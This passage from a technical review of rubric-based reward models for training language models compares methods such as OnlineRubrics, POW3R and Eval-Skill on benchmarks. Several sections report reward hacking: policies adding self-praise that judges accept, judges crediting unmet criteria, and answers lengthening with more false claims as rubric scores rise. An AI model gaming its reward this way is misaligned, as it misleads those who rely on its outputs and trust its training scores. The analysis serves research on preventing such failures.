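4. It measures each response's distance from the ideal profile, D⁺, and from the worst profile, D⁻. The quality reward is D⁻/(D⁺ + D⁻), which runs from 0 to 1.

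In a worked example, the policy wrote eight love poems, and the judge compared them on originality, the contrast the user had asked for, poetic craft and sincerity. The best poem had win rates between 0.82 and 0.93. It was 0.013 from the ideal profile and 0.232 from the worst, which gave it a reward of 0.95, while the weakest poem got 0.07. The adaptive part of the weights made little difference, because the original importance made up 84 per cent of the mixture and no weight moved by more than about 0.01.

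The weights can change from group to group, but all responses within a group are scored using the same criteria, weights and profiles. This makes rewards comparable within each group, as GRPO requires. In the invented cycle example, all three responses would get 0.5 if the three criteria were equally important.

The rewards still depend on which other responses are in the group. Suppose response A wins on one of two equally important criteria and response B wins on the other, so both get a reward of 0.5. Adding a third response that falls between them on the criterion A won and below both on the one B won raises A's reward to 0.69 and leaves B's at 0.5.

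Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with several kinds of reward, using groups of eight. The table gives benchmark scores and the amount of text the judge processed, where they reported it.

| Reward | Judge calls per group | Judge tokens (billions) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | WritingBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatrixReward | 112 | 2.00 | 85.4 | 41.2 | 61.8 | 63.7 | 63.0 |
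| MatrixReward, all criteria in one call | 28 | 0.52 | 83.5 | 40.9 | 61.1 | 63.5 | 62.2 |
| Win rate from overall pairwise verdicts | 28 | 0.58 | 83.6 | 40.0 | 60.6 | 63.0 | 61.8 |
| MatrixReward from pointwise scores | – | – | 72.3 | 36.9 | 60.4 | 61.8 | 57.9 |
| Best pointwise alternative | 8 | 0.07 | 68.2 | 33.5 | 61.1 | 61.6 | 56.1 |

Most of MatrixReward's improvement comes from comparing pairs. Replacing pairwise comparisons with separate scores lowers its average by 5.2 points, while replacing the whole matrix with one overall verdict per pair lowers it by only 1.2. A simple weighted average of the win rates on each criterion scored 59.8, worse than the overall verdicts, so judging criteria separately helped only in combination with the distance formula. The full method uses almost 30 times as many judge tokens as the best pointwise alternative, even though it judges each pair in only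 one order.

The benchmarks may favour pairwise training. More than four fifths of the 5.2-point gap comes from AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, which score a model by comparing its answers with those of a baseline. Shen and colleagues also used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the judge both in training and on all four benchmarks. If that judge favours an assertive tone when it sees two responses together, the policy could have learned to write assertively and then received higher scores for it.

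## Criteria that change while the policy is trained

A rubric can rank today's responses well and fail a few hundred training steps later, because the policy that writes the responses has changed. Part of the reason lies in the arithmetic of GRPO. If p_j is the share of a group's responses that meet criterion j, that criterion moves the reward of response i away from the group's mean by

w_j·(c_j(x, y_i) − p_j) / Σ w_j

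Once every response meets the criterion, this amount is zero for all of them, however large the weight.

Suppose the prompt-specific rubric for the blue-sky question works as intended. After enough training, every answer meets all three criteria and scores 1, even if it also contains a false remark about sunsets. Other new faults can raise the score. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes one that earlier researchers had found, in which policies began to praise their own answers with lines like "The following advice is the most relevant", and the judge often accepted the praise. Few people writing a rubric before training would think to forbid such self-praise.

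### Higher rubric scores, worse responses

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effects of keeping rubrics fixed throughout training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. A panel of three stronger models that were not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then assessed the results.

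The reward can rise without any improvement in the responses if the judge credits criteria they don't meet. Every 25 steps, the researchers measured the share of newly credited criteria, by weight, that all three panel members judged unmet. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent on science. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and showed no upward trend. On HealthBench, the medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B finished at 0.316.

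A response can also meet the criteria and still be poor in ways the rubric doesn't mention. To detect this, Mahmoud and colleagues needed a measure of quality that did not use the rubric. They showed the panel a question with two responses, one from the original model and one from the trained policy. Each panel member rated both responses from 1 to 7 on five dimensions and gave each an overall mark. The researchers averaged the ratings over both orders of presentation. These are the results for the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B:

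| Model | Completeness | Factual correctness | Conciseness | Relevance | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.56 | 4.85 | 5.71 | 5.91 | 5.76 | 4.91 |
| After training | 5.63 | 4.00 | 2.80 | 4.82 | 5.61 | 3.89 |

The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent when it did not.

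Despite its name, the "rubric-free" measure has instructions that amount to a fixed general rubric. They state that a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The trained policy's answers were nearly three times as long as the original model's, so they were bound to do badly on conciseness. The rating for factual correctness also depends on the number of errors, not their share of all claims. As the policy met more of the rubric's demands for content, its answers contained more incorrect claims, but the proportion of incorrect claims did not rise. Still, someone reading medical advice is worse off with more false statements, even if there are also more true ones.

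### What the rubrics left out

The content of the rubrics may explain why this happened. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 rubric items from 500 prompts. Items that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2 per cent of the weight. Items that require a response to avoid something, such as an error or an invented detail, carried 8.6 per cent, and the rest fitted neither type. The table shows the percentage of items of each type, and of some subtypes, that the responses satisfied.

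| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something to include | 90.2 | 27.6 | 42.5 |
| – specific statements | 49.4 | 21.1 | 33.7 |
| – safety disclaimers | 8.4 | 25.6 | 60.4 |
| Something to avoid | 8.6 | 51.6 | 49.6 |
| – incorrect content | 3.6 | 36.2 | 39.1 |
| – other prohibited content | 5.0 | 59.4 | 53.0 |

Disclaimers improved most, probably because a policy can include the same advice to see a doctor in almost any answer, but the panel's safety rating fell slightly. Listing what an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it might mislead or ramble, so other rubrics probably have this imbalance too. The split is 76.1 to 22.5 per cent in HealthBench, which physicians wrote.

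The trained policy still failed more than half of the inclusion criteria, so it had more to learn from the rubrics. Quality fell while most criteria could still distinguish between responses. Adding criteria only after the old ones can no longer do so would therefore be too late.

These findings are correlations from one training run per configuration. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a policy on more balanced rubrics or on rubrics that change during training, although they suggest both as next steps.

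### How OnlineRubrics adds criteria

Rezaei and colleagues had already tried changing the rubric. Their method, OnlineRubrics, starts from a rubric written for the prompt and adds to it at every training step:

1. The current policy and a control model both respond to the prompt. The control is either the original model or the policy from the previous step.
2. A language model, o3-mini, compares eight pairs, each with one response from either source. It reads the existing rubric and writes weighted criteria for differences that the rubric doesn't cover. Its instructions also tell it to look for signs of reward hacking.
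3. A model merges the duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. A judge, GPT-4.1-mini, grades each response against the original and new criteria together.

The next time the prompt comes up, the method discards the added criteria and starts again from the original rubric.

In one example, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two responses mention this. One adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and the other adds that the solid formed is slightly soluble in acidic conditions. Both get full marks, although Rezaei and colleagues consider the first addition useful and the second irrelevant.

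Suppose o3-mini adds two criteria worth 3 points each, one for stating that the limewater test is specific to carbon dioxide and one for leaving out unrelated details. Both responses scored 9/9 on the original rubric, but now the first scores 15/15 and the second 9/15. The statement about specificity is false, because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky. The new criterion would therefore reward the policy for repeating an error that had no effect on the score under the original rubric.

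The new criteria come from pairs of responses, so they depend on which responses the policy and the control produced at that step. The rubric is still not pair-specific, because the judge applies the same list of criteria to every response in the group, one at a time.

Rezaei and colleagues motivate the method with a bound. Let g_U be the policy's gradient under the true reward, g_R its gradient under the rubric, and w_I the weights of the true criteria that the rubric lacks. Then:

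‖g_U − g_R‖ ≤ √E[‖∇ log π(y|x)‖²] · Σ|w_I|

Adding a missing criterion to the rubric shrinks the sum of the missing criteria's weights. But the bound assumes that every criterion in the rubric belongs there and has the right weight. If the rubric writer adds a false criterion, its weight must be added to the sum. For example, if the missing criteria have a total weight of 6, adding a real one with weight 2 and a false one with weight 3 raises the sum to 7, so the bound gets worse.

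### Results with OnlineRubrics

Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 general prompts and, separately, on 1,864 expert questions in science and mathematics, each with a human-written rubric. The comparison included a judge's overall score without a rubric, the human rubrics alone, and two other ways of extending them. One added the same requirements to every rubric, and the other added criteria that o3-mini derived from single responses. The rubric scores in the table are from held-out prompts and use only human-written criteria. GPQA is a test of difficult science questions.

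| Reward | General rubric score | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | Arena-Hard | Expert rubric score | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 33.6 | 34.7 |
| Judge without rubric | 58.8 | 42.2 | 26.9 | 51.0 | 36.7 | 34.5 |
| Human rubric | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 39.2 | 36.2 |
| Human rubric and universal requirements | 59.4 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 39.7 | 36.6 |
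| Human rubric and single-response criteria | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 40.9 | 33.6 |
| OnlineRubrics, original model as control | 62.7 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 41.4 | 37.6 |
| OnlineRubrics, previous policy as control | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 41.5 | 38.1 |

Both versions beat the human rubric on every measure in the table. The largest gain, 8.6 points on AlpacaEval, shrinks to 2.4 after the correction for length. Longer answers probably explain much of that gain, even though the method is supposed to detect needless detail.

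Criteria from single responses did almost as well as OnlineRubrics on the held-out rubrics but worse on the public benchmarks. Rezaei and colleagues attribute the difference to comparing pairs. But the experiment also changed how current the responses were. The single responses came from the original model, so o3-mini had no examples of faults that the policy developed later.

A separate judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also compared each policy's responses with the original model's, without seeing any rubric. On general prompts, the untrained model's win rate was 39.0 per cent, below 50 because a win counted only if the judge picked the same response in both orders. Training on the unchanged human rubric raised the win rate to 62.2 per cent, and OnlineRubrics raised it to 68.2. So fixed rubrics do not always produce the decline that Mahmoud and colleagues found with the same base model. The two studies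 used different rubrics, prompts and judging instructions. Gemini's instructions include depth and level of detail as qualities to consider, while the panel's include conciseness.

### Changing the weights

A developer can also keep the criteria and change how much each one counts. POW3R, from Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, keeps the human weights as the standard for evaluation but shifts the training reward towards criteria the current policy can learn from. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) gives its reward for response i as

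R_i = (1/|K|)·Σ_C [Σ_(j in C) w_j·α_j·c_ij / Σ_(j in C) w_j·α_j]

where the criteria fall into |K| categories C, w_j is the human weight and α_j is a multiplier. The multiplier depends on how much the responses in a group differ on criterion j. POW3R smooths it over training steps and keeps it within set limits, so a single unusual group cannot change it much.

*RuACT* (2026) uses a simpler rule based on the same idea, with the multiplier 1 + 2·p_j·(1 − p_j). The multiplier is 1 when all the responses pass criterion j or all fail it, and reaches its maximum of 1.5 when half of them pass. If the responses differ on only one criterion, GRPO's scaling produces the same update whatever that criterion's weight, so the multipliers matter only when the responses differ on at least two.

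If four out of eight responses meet criterion A and only one meets criterion B, the multipliers are 1.5 for A and about 1.22 for B, so A gains influence relative to B. *CompoWorld* (2026), which trains agents, favours B because its weights are proportional to λ + (1 − p_j) for a constant λ. *MetaRubric* (2026) also shifts weight towards criteria that the policy keeps failing. It adjusts groups of similar criteria together, and its constraints are meant to preserve the rubric's original priorities. The choice depends on whether a policy learns more from a criterion it often meets by chance or from one it rarely meets. A rule based on variation will also wrongly treat a criterion that the judge grades almost at random as highly informative, because about half the responses pass.

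The evidence for reweighting criteria during training is mixed. *CompoWorld* reports a smoothed evaluation score of about 0.75 with reweighting and 0.70 without it. When Shen and colleagues ran POW3R as a baseline for MatrixReward, it averaged 53.0 on their four benchmarks, against 54.8 for ordinary GRPO. With a second base model, POW3R scored 35.3 and GRPO 38.3. However, their GRPO baseline gave each response a single overall score, so the two methods differed in more than their weights.

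Reweighting can restore some influence to a neglected criterion against factual errors, but it cannot penalise a fault that no criterion in the rubric covers, such as self-praise.

### Refining a rubric with strong responses

A rubric writer can also try to anticipate where training will lead. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that errors in a reward matter most among the best responses, since training pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest. They put both true quality and the reward on a scale from 0 to 1, so that 0.9 means better than 90 per cent of the original policy's responses. Let f turn true quality into the reward. Under the usual objective with a KL penalty β, the trained policy's average true quality is

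∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u)·e^(u/β) du / (β·(e^(1/β) − 1))

The factor e^(u/β) grows rapidly with u, so the integral depends mostly on the highest values of u. With β = 0.01, a perfect reward gives an average quality of 0.99. Reversing the order of the worst half of responses leaves this average practically unchanged, but reversing the best half reduces it to 0.51.

The theorem assumes that responses of equal quality receive equal rewards. A reward that favours longer answers regardless of quality violates this assumption, so the theorem doesn't cover one of the most common kinds of reward hacking.

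In one method, GPT-4.1 writes a rubric from the prompt, then reads two strong responses and adds or refines criteria to tell them apart. It can repeat this for several rounds, each time with the two responses that score highest under the current rubric. In a medical example, two good responses tied until the model added a requirement to mention that urgent imaging was needed to confirm the diagnosis.

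Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with the resulting rubrics. The table shows win rates against Qwen3-8B and, for the health policy, the HealthBench score.

| Responses used to refine the rubric | General | Health | HealthBench | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 21.7 | 0.300 | 37.2 |
| One pair from a weaker model | 33.5 | 22.4 | 0.291 | 39.1 |
| One pair from a stronger model | 36.8 | 26.5 | 0.316 | 42.2 |
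| Four pairs from the stronger model | 38.7 | 31.4 | 0.335 | 48.9 |
| Four pairs from several strong models | 39.7 | 34.4 | 0.351 | 49.6 |

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the responses for the win rates. The researchers chose one model for both roles to rule out disagreement between them, but this makes the HealthBench scores more independent evidence than the win rates. Refinement with four pairs from the stronger model also raised the rubrics' accuracy on pairs of high-quality responses from 40.3 to 49.2 per cent, counting ties as errors. Refinement with several strong models gave slightly lower accuracy, 47.9 per cent, but produced the best policies, so accuracy on high-quality responses can't fully explain the policies' quality.

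In longer training runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics, or on rubrics refined with one pair, peaked early and then declined. Policies trained on rubrics from the most diverse refinement also declined, but much later.

These rubrics were derived from pairs in advance and did not change during training. If such fixed criteria can delay reward hacking, some of OnlineRubrics' advantage may come from having a fuller rubric rather than from updating it. Rezaei and colleagues did not test a version of OnlineRubrics whose criteria were written once from pairs and then frozen.

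### Whether a moving rubric prevents reward hacking

The argument for changing the rubric during training is that a policy needs many updates before it regularly uses a trick that earns extra reward. If a criterion against the trick is added as soon as the trick is noticeable, the extra reward disappears before the trick becomes common. This is plausible for self-praise, and it is a better argument than CARMO's theorem, which doesn't model a policy that adapts to its reward.

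Changing the criteria fixes only weaknesses in the criteria themselves. A policy can also exploit the judge's mistakes, and the same judge applies the new criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 criteria that judges had wrongly marked as met by the type of mistake. In 36.0 per cent, the judge accepted a response that met only part of the criterion. In 34.6 per cent, it treated something unstated as stated, and in 29.4 per cent it matched the content too loosely. These proportions barely changed during training and were similar for the weak and strong judges. A policy that learns to touch on every topic without meeting the full requirement could keep earning credit however often the criteria change.

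OnlineRubrics may even add opportunities for this. One criterion it generated for a chemistry question asks for reaction details that are specific, precise and quantitatively justified, that reflect well-known pathways, and that improve clarity and reproducibility. A judge can easily give credit to a response that meets only half of these requirements.

The rubric writer's mistakes also enter the reward without a person checking them. For the same question, about making a compound from glyoxal, the published example for the version that uses the previous policy as control lists criteria about protecting human neurons. This may be a mistake in preparing the figure, but if o3-mini did write those criteria for that prompt, they would have penalised every relevant answer. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) trains the rubric generator with GRPO alongside the policy. The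 generator could then learn to exploit its own reward, and RightDiff's verdict-only training has shown that such a model can become more accurate while giving worse reasons.

A changing rubric also makes rewards from different steps hard to compare. The second limewater response would drop from 1.0 to 0.6 after the new criteria appeared, even though its text was the same. GRPO can still work, because all the responses in a group are scored with the same rubric. But the developer can no longer tell from the reward curve whether the policy is improving, the rubric is getting stricter, or both.

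Rezaei and colleagues deal with this by evaluating every version against a fixed set of human criteria. That makes the scores comparable, but they again miss any fault that nobody listed. As another check, Mahmoud and colleagues have the policy write responses with the rubric in view, then measure how much less probable those responses are under the policy without the rubric. In their runs, this gap narrowed as the panel's scores rose, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and stopped narrowing at about the time those scores peaked. However, they used fixed rubrics. If the rubric shown to the policy changed between checkpoints, the gap, like the reward, would not be comparable across them.

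Researchers have found that judge errors grow under fixed rubrics, that decline starts later with better fixed rubrics, and that final scores are higher with OnlineRubrics. They have not measured whether updating a rubric slows the growth in wrongly credited criteria, or how often the added criteria are wrong.

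## Fixed principles with adaptive parts

Some reward models keep part of their standard fixed and let the rest vary. PaTaRM, for example, starts with a short fixed list of criteria for each type of task and adds its own. A developer can read and correct the fixed part before training starts, and every comparison is then judged partly by a shared standard. Depending on the system, the fixed part can be the criteria, the whole text, a rubric for each kind of task, or only the principles behind the criteria.

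### Fixed criteria with weights set by the prompt

ArmoRM, a scalar model that Wang, Xiong and colleagues published in 2024, is an early example. It predicts a response's ratings on 19 named objectives, such as truthfulness, safety and the readability of code, and adds them up:

r(x,y) = Σ_k g_k(x)·r_k(x,y)

Here r_k is the predicted rating on objective k, and g_k(x) is its weight. A small neural network, the gating network, takes the prompt x and outputs the weights, which are never negative and always sum to 1. It learns from preference pairs.

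Suppose a refusal scores 0.9 on safety and 0.2 on helpfulness, while an answer that complies scores 0.3 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 for safety and 0.2 for helpfulness, the refusal wins by 0.76 to 0.42. With the weights reversed, it loses by 0.34 to 0.78. The weights don't depend on the response, so all responses to a prompt still fall into a single ranking.

A developer can see how much weight safety received on a given prompt, but not why the model gave a response a low safety rating. The gating network also can't give weight to a quality that none of the 19 objectives measures. Support Vector Rubrics later used a similar formula with written criteria, which a judge checks one by one.

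### One general rubric from 70 comparisons

Auto-Rubric, from Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, uses the same text for every prompt but derives it from labelled pairs. Qwen3-32B reads a pair and writes criteria that explain the preference. If a judge using those criteria picks the wrong response, the model revises them, up to ten times. After every ten pairs, an algorithm selects from all the criteria so far a set R that covers as many different ideas as possible. It does this by maximising

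C(R) = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²·|R|))

where each column of E is a vector representing the meaning of one criterion, |R| is the number of criteria, and ε is 0.5. With vectors of length 1 and natural logarithms, a single criterion gives 0.80. Adding an unrelated one raises the value to 1.10, while adding an exact copy leaves it at 0.80. If the set already has two unrelated criteria, adding a copy of one lowers the value from 1.10 to 1.07. The algorithm stops when new pairs no longer add anything, which happened after 70 pairs and about 60 criteria. A model then organised these under five headings: factual accuracy, compliance with requirements, clarity, coverage, and fidelity to context.

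The formula measures variety, not usefulness, so an odd criterion can be selected because it resembles no other. Selecting by variety still scored 3.2 points higher on RewardBench 2 than selecting at random.

The headings resemble the general list that CARMO competed against, but each has more concrete checks under it. Under the heading on missing information, a response should state its assumptions or ask for clarification instead of inventing details. This would apply to the RubricBench question about savings over 30 years, for which a model-written rubric failed to penalise an invented interest rate. A general rubric can therefore include a criterion that a model misses when it writes a rubric for one prompt.

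The table shows average accuracy (%) on RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The Arena-Hard prompt is a set of judging instructions written by people. ICAI (Inverse Constitutional AI) is an earlier method for extracting principles from preferences.

| Judge | No rubric | Arena-Hard prompt | ICAI | Auto-Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.8 | 82.3 | 84.5 | 84.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.0 | 82.9 | 85.6 | 84.6 |
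| Qwen3-32B | 82.5 | 82.9 | 83.5 | 86.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.0 | 88.5 | 89.2 | 89.3 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 77.9 | 76.2 | 79.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 86.3 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 88.9 |

The rubric raised all six judges' scores by 1.6 to 4.0 points. Its advantage over ICAI was clear for Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o, but small or negative for the three other Qwen models. The choice of pairs hardly mattered, since accuracy on RewardBench 2 had a standard deviation of less than 0.4 points across five runs with different samples.

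The fixed rubric raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on RewardBench 2's safety questions from 77.1 to 87.5 per cent. Prompt-specific rubrics lowered accuracy on these questions, and the fixed rubric may avoid this because it isn't built around what a harmful request asks for.

Xie and colleagues emphasise that Qwen3-8B, using a rubric derived from 70 preference pairs, scored 80.9 per cent on RewardBench 2, while a Skywork scalar model trained on 26 million pairs scored 78.2 per cent. But Qwen3-8B scored 74.4 per cent without a rubric, so most of its ability came from its own training and from reasoning at length and voting ten times on each question. Another Skywork model of similar size averaged 90.9 per cent on the four benchmarks, higher than any judge in the table.

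In one example, a C++ function had to return a pair of values but returned a list of numbers. The judge missed the error without the rubric, but caught it when it checked the return type against the rubric's general criterion on compliance, which doesn't mention code.

### A category rubric with up to two extra checks

In *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2026) add a small adaptive part to a larger fixed one. Their system, AdaptRubric, evaluates agents that operate apps and websites through the screen. The reward model receives the user's instruction and up to ten screenshots, and evaluates whether the agent completed the task.

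AdaptRubric has eight fixed rubrics for categories such as creating, deleting or sending something. Each lists verification steps, common pitfalls and special rules. A model assigns the instruction to a category and may add one or two checks. Each added check must be based on an explicit phrase, value or constraint in the instruction. If nothing needs adding, the model can leave the rubric unchanged, which should reduce the risk of invented requirements. PaTaRM, by contrast, must always write at least one criterion.

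In one case, the user wanted text at the top of a note, but the agent put it below the existing content. Other reward models accepted the result because the text itself was correct. AdaptRubric added a check on placement and rejected it. AdaptRubric derives its added checks from the instruction alone, so the complete rubric has the form R(x) and is the same for every attempt at a task.

With Qwen3.5-122B as the judge, accuracy on 1,409 recorded attempts was 81.5 per cent with neither the category rubric nor the extra checks, 84.9 with the rubric alone, 85.2 with the checks alone and 86.9 with both. The two parts overlap somewhat, since their combined gain of 5.4 points is less than the 7.1 points their separate gains add up to. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the two-check limit or of the option to add nothing.

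AdaptRubric's lead over other systems is smaller than it first appears. Xiong and colleagues report that it was 2.9 points more accurate than the average of two baselines, but it was 1.7 points more accurate than the better one, ZeroGUI. In reinforcement learning, AdaptRubric raised an agent's success rate from 19.7 to 23.9 per cent, while three other reward models raised it to between 22.2 and 23.1. If the test used all 117 tasks in that environment, which fits the percentages, the agent completed 28 tasks with AdaptRubric and 26 or 27 with the others. The researchers had also developed the category rubrics partly from attempts in the same environment.

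### Fixed principles behind pair-specific rubrics

OpenRS holds less constant across comparisons than AdaptRubric does. Its judge writes new criteria and weights for every pair of responses, following a meta-rubric of general and domain-specific principles. Jia and colleagues improve the general principles and the domain-specific ones in different ways.

The general principles come from an automated search that starts with a version written by experts. The search keeps four versions at a time, and a language model makes eight edited copies of each by adding, deleting or changing criteria. A judge then applies each of the 32 copies to labelled comparisons, and the four most accurate go into the next round. The editing model is given only the resulting accuracy, not the comparisons, so it can't write a rule for a particular case. Choosing the best of many versions on one dataset can still favour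 principles that happen to suit that dataset.

The editing model also learns from the results through a modified version of GRPO. Standard GRPO rewards an edit for being better than average, even if it makes the rubric worse. Suppose four edits change accuracy by −5, −5, −5 and −1 points. The average is −4, so the last edit gets a positive signal even though it lowered accuracy. Jia and colleagues therefore update the model only on the best four of the 32 edits. In their experiments, this gave steadier improvement than standard GRPO, while a model that wasn't updated soon stopped finding better edits. But if all 32 edits are harmful, so are the best four, and the published algorithm doesn't carry the unedited versions forward.

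People help refine the domain principles. The developers compare the judge's verdicts with human labels, look for recurring mistakes and propose edits. Experts review each proposal before it goes into the rubric, and the developers test the new version on separate comparisons. Each change therefore comes with a reason, whereas the automated search shows only that accuracy went up.

The automatic checks are also fixed, and they can adjust a response's reward or disqualify it. In the blue-sky example, answer A beat answer B by 0.67 in the pairwise comparison but broke the word limit. If B is the anchor and has a pairwise score of 0, A's reward is 0.67 − γ and B's is γ, where γ is the weight of the check. B therefore gets the higher reward if γ is above about 0.33. The pairwise score already includes length as a criterion, so A is penalized twice for the same fault, and a developer has to account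 for this when setting γ.

The OpenRS principles specify what the judge should consider, but not how much weight to give accuracy relative to tone in a particular comparison. The judge sets that weight after reading both responses.

### One document for each domain

Yue and colleagues, who had found that rubrics written for each prompt often mislead judges, propose using no generated rubrics. Their method, Eval-Skill, produces one document per domain, such as factuality or mathematics, and includes it in the judge's instructions for every comparison in that domain. The document, which they call a skill, contains a workflow and a list of principles. The workflow sets out the evaluation steps and their order of priority. Each principle has a condition, a rule, an example and a mistake to avoid.

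The rubric's text is fixed, but its conditional rules can make the verdict depend on the prompt, a single response or the whole comparison. In the document for factuality, one rule applies when the prompt specifies a time period, another when a response makes specific factual claims, and a third when several responses are still tied after the other checks.

This document ranks factual accuracy above explicit instructions, so answer A beats answer B in the blue-sky example. If B gave the correct cause, both answers would be accurate and B would win for keeping to the word limit. No one has to write new criteria or weights for the second case.

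An order of priorities gives a consistent ranking if the judge always assesses a response the same way and moves to the next priority only when two responses tie exactly on the current one. If it also moves on when they nearly tie, cycles can return. Suppose responses A, B and C score 3, 2 and 1 for accuracy and 1, 2 and 3 for clarity, and the judge ignores a one-point difference in accuracy. Then B beats A on clarity, C beats B on clarity, and A beats C on accuracy.

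### How Eval-Skill finds the document

The method needs 100 labelled cases for each domain and doesn't change the judge's parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with its reasoning mode on, writes the documents in two stages, the workflow first and the principles second:

1. It reads attempts at judging the cases in batches of four, together with the correct answers and explanations of them, and drafts a workflow for each batch.
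2. Using the drafts as a guide, it writes five new workflows with different priorities. The judge tries each one on all 100 cases. The two most accurate survive, and the model merges them to make a third.
3. The judge evaluates the cases again with each of the three workflows. The model adds principles to address what went wrong in each batch, then combines the batches into one document per workflow.
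4. The model takes the most accurate of these documents and combines its batches again in different orders, which produces several more versions. The final choice is the most accurate version on the 100 cases, with or without principles.

The whole search usually takes one to two hours on one or two GPUs. Yue and colleagues generate several workflows because two with opposite priorities are hard to merge without distorting both. Repeatedly revising a single document didn't steadily improve accuracy, which rose and fell over six rounds.

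For Qwen3-8B, leaving out the exploration of workflows reduced accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.5 to 67.0 per cent. But a one-stage version that produced only principles reached 69.8 per cent and was slightly better than the full method on the original RewardBench. Conditional principles can evidently give about the same accuracy without a separate workflow, perhaps because a condition can also express an order of steps.

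### Results on RewardBench 2

The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of judges given no guidance, rubrics written for each prompt, Eval-Skill, or a naive version of Eval-Skill that also uses one document per domain but omits the two-stage search. Each judge wrote its own rubrics, except Rubric-ARM's judge, which used rubrics from the writer it was trained with.

| Judge | No guidance | Rubric for each prompt | Naive document | Eval-Skill |
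|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.80 | 46.10 | 62.31 | 67.55 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.04 | 50.63 | 62.92 | 70.48 |
| Rubric-ARM's judge | 62.01 | 60.79 | – | 75.35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.27 | 68.69 | 84.91 | 86.78 |

Even without the search, a fixed document scored at least 12 points higher than rubrics written for each prompt. The search added 7.6 points for Qwen3-8B but only 1.9 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so a strong judge gets most of the benefit without it.

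More than two thirds of the naive document's gain for Qwen3-8B came from safety questions, where the model's own rubrics had made the judge much less accurate. The naive document raised the safety score from 69.6 to 90.7 per cent, and Eval-Skill raised it to 93.3. Even the factuality document includes a rule that a safe refusal beats a harmful or invented answer, and warns against treating the refusal as evasive. A fixed document supplies this rule for every prompt, so the model doesn't have to generate it each time it writes a rubric.

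### How much of the gain is specific to the benchmark

Yue and colleagues took the 100 cases from the same benchmark domain they then tested on. They held out the test cases, so the judge couldn't have had access to the answers. But the model that wrote the document was given 100 correct labels, and it may have learned a standard of correctness specific to RewardBench 2. Each test case also came with a known domain, which was used to choose the judge's document. A judge without guidance didn't benefit from the labels or the known domains.

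Some of the transfer tests are relevant to this objection. The table shows Qwen3-8B's accuracy with documents developed on other benchmarks, calculated from the relative changes Yue and colleagues report.

| Tested on | No document | Document from the same domain | Best from another benchmark | Worst from another benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, factuality | 52.2 | 64.3 | 59.4 | 48.7 |
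| RewardBench 2, focus | 74.4 | 80.5 | 76.6 | 67.2 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 67.0 | 74.4 | 75.2 | 61.7 |
| RewardBench 2, mathematics | 59.0 | 71.5 | 71.5 | 65.5 |
| RM-Bench, mathematics | 70.4 | 82.4 | 93.1 | 81.8 |

In mathematics, a document from another benchmark worked as well as the domain's own or better, so the labelling conventions of one benchmark can't account for the gain there. The best outside document kept about 60 per cent of the improvement on factuality and about a third on focus. In the chat domains, the worst outside document was always worse than using no document. The "best" column somewhat overstates the likely benefit, since someone choosing a document for new prompts wouldn't know in advance which would work best.

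The transfer table leaves out safety, where Qwen3-8B improved most. Views differ on when a model should refuse, and 100 labels could be enough to write one such convention into the document, so the safety gain most needs a transfer test.

Auto-Rubric shows that a fixed text can help without any labels from the benchmark. Its 70 pairs came from datasets separate from the test benchmarks, and it raised Qwen3-8B's score on RewardBench 2 by 6.5 points with the model's reasoning mode on. Eval-Skill raised the score by 9.0 points in that mode, from 67.6 to 76.6. The 2.5-point difference doesn't measure benchmark-specific learning, because the two groups used different numbers of votes and Yue and colleagues left out one of the six domains.

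Yue and colleagues also developed a single document for all of JudgeBench to test whether one could cover several domains. Its workflow has separate branches, which require the judge to trace a sample input by hand for code and to work out the answer before looking at the responses for mathematics. The document helped stronger judges but not Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, which apparently had trouble following the branches. A developer with a weak judge would therefore need separate documents and a reliable way to sort prompts among them.

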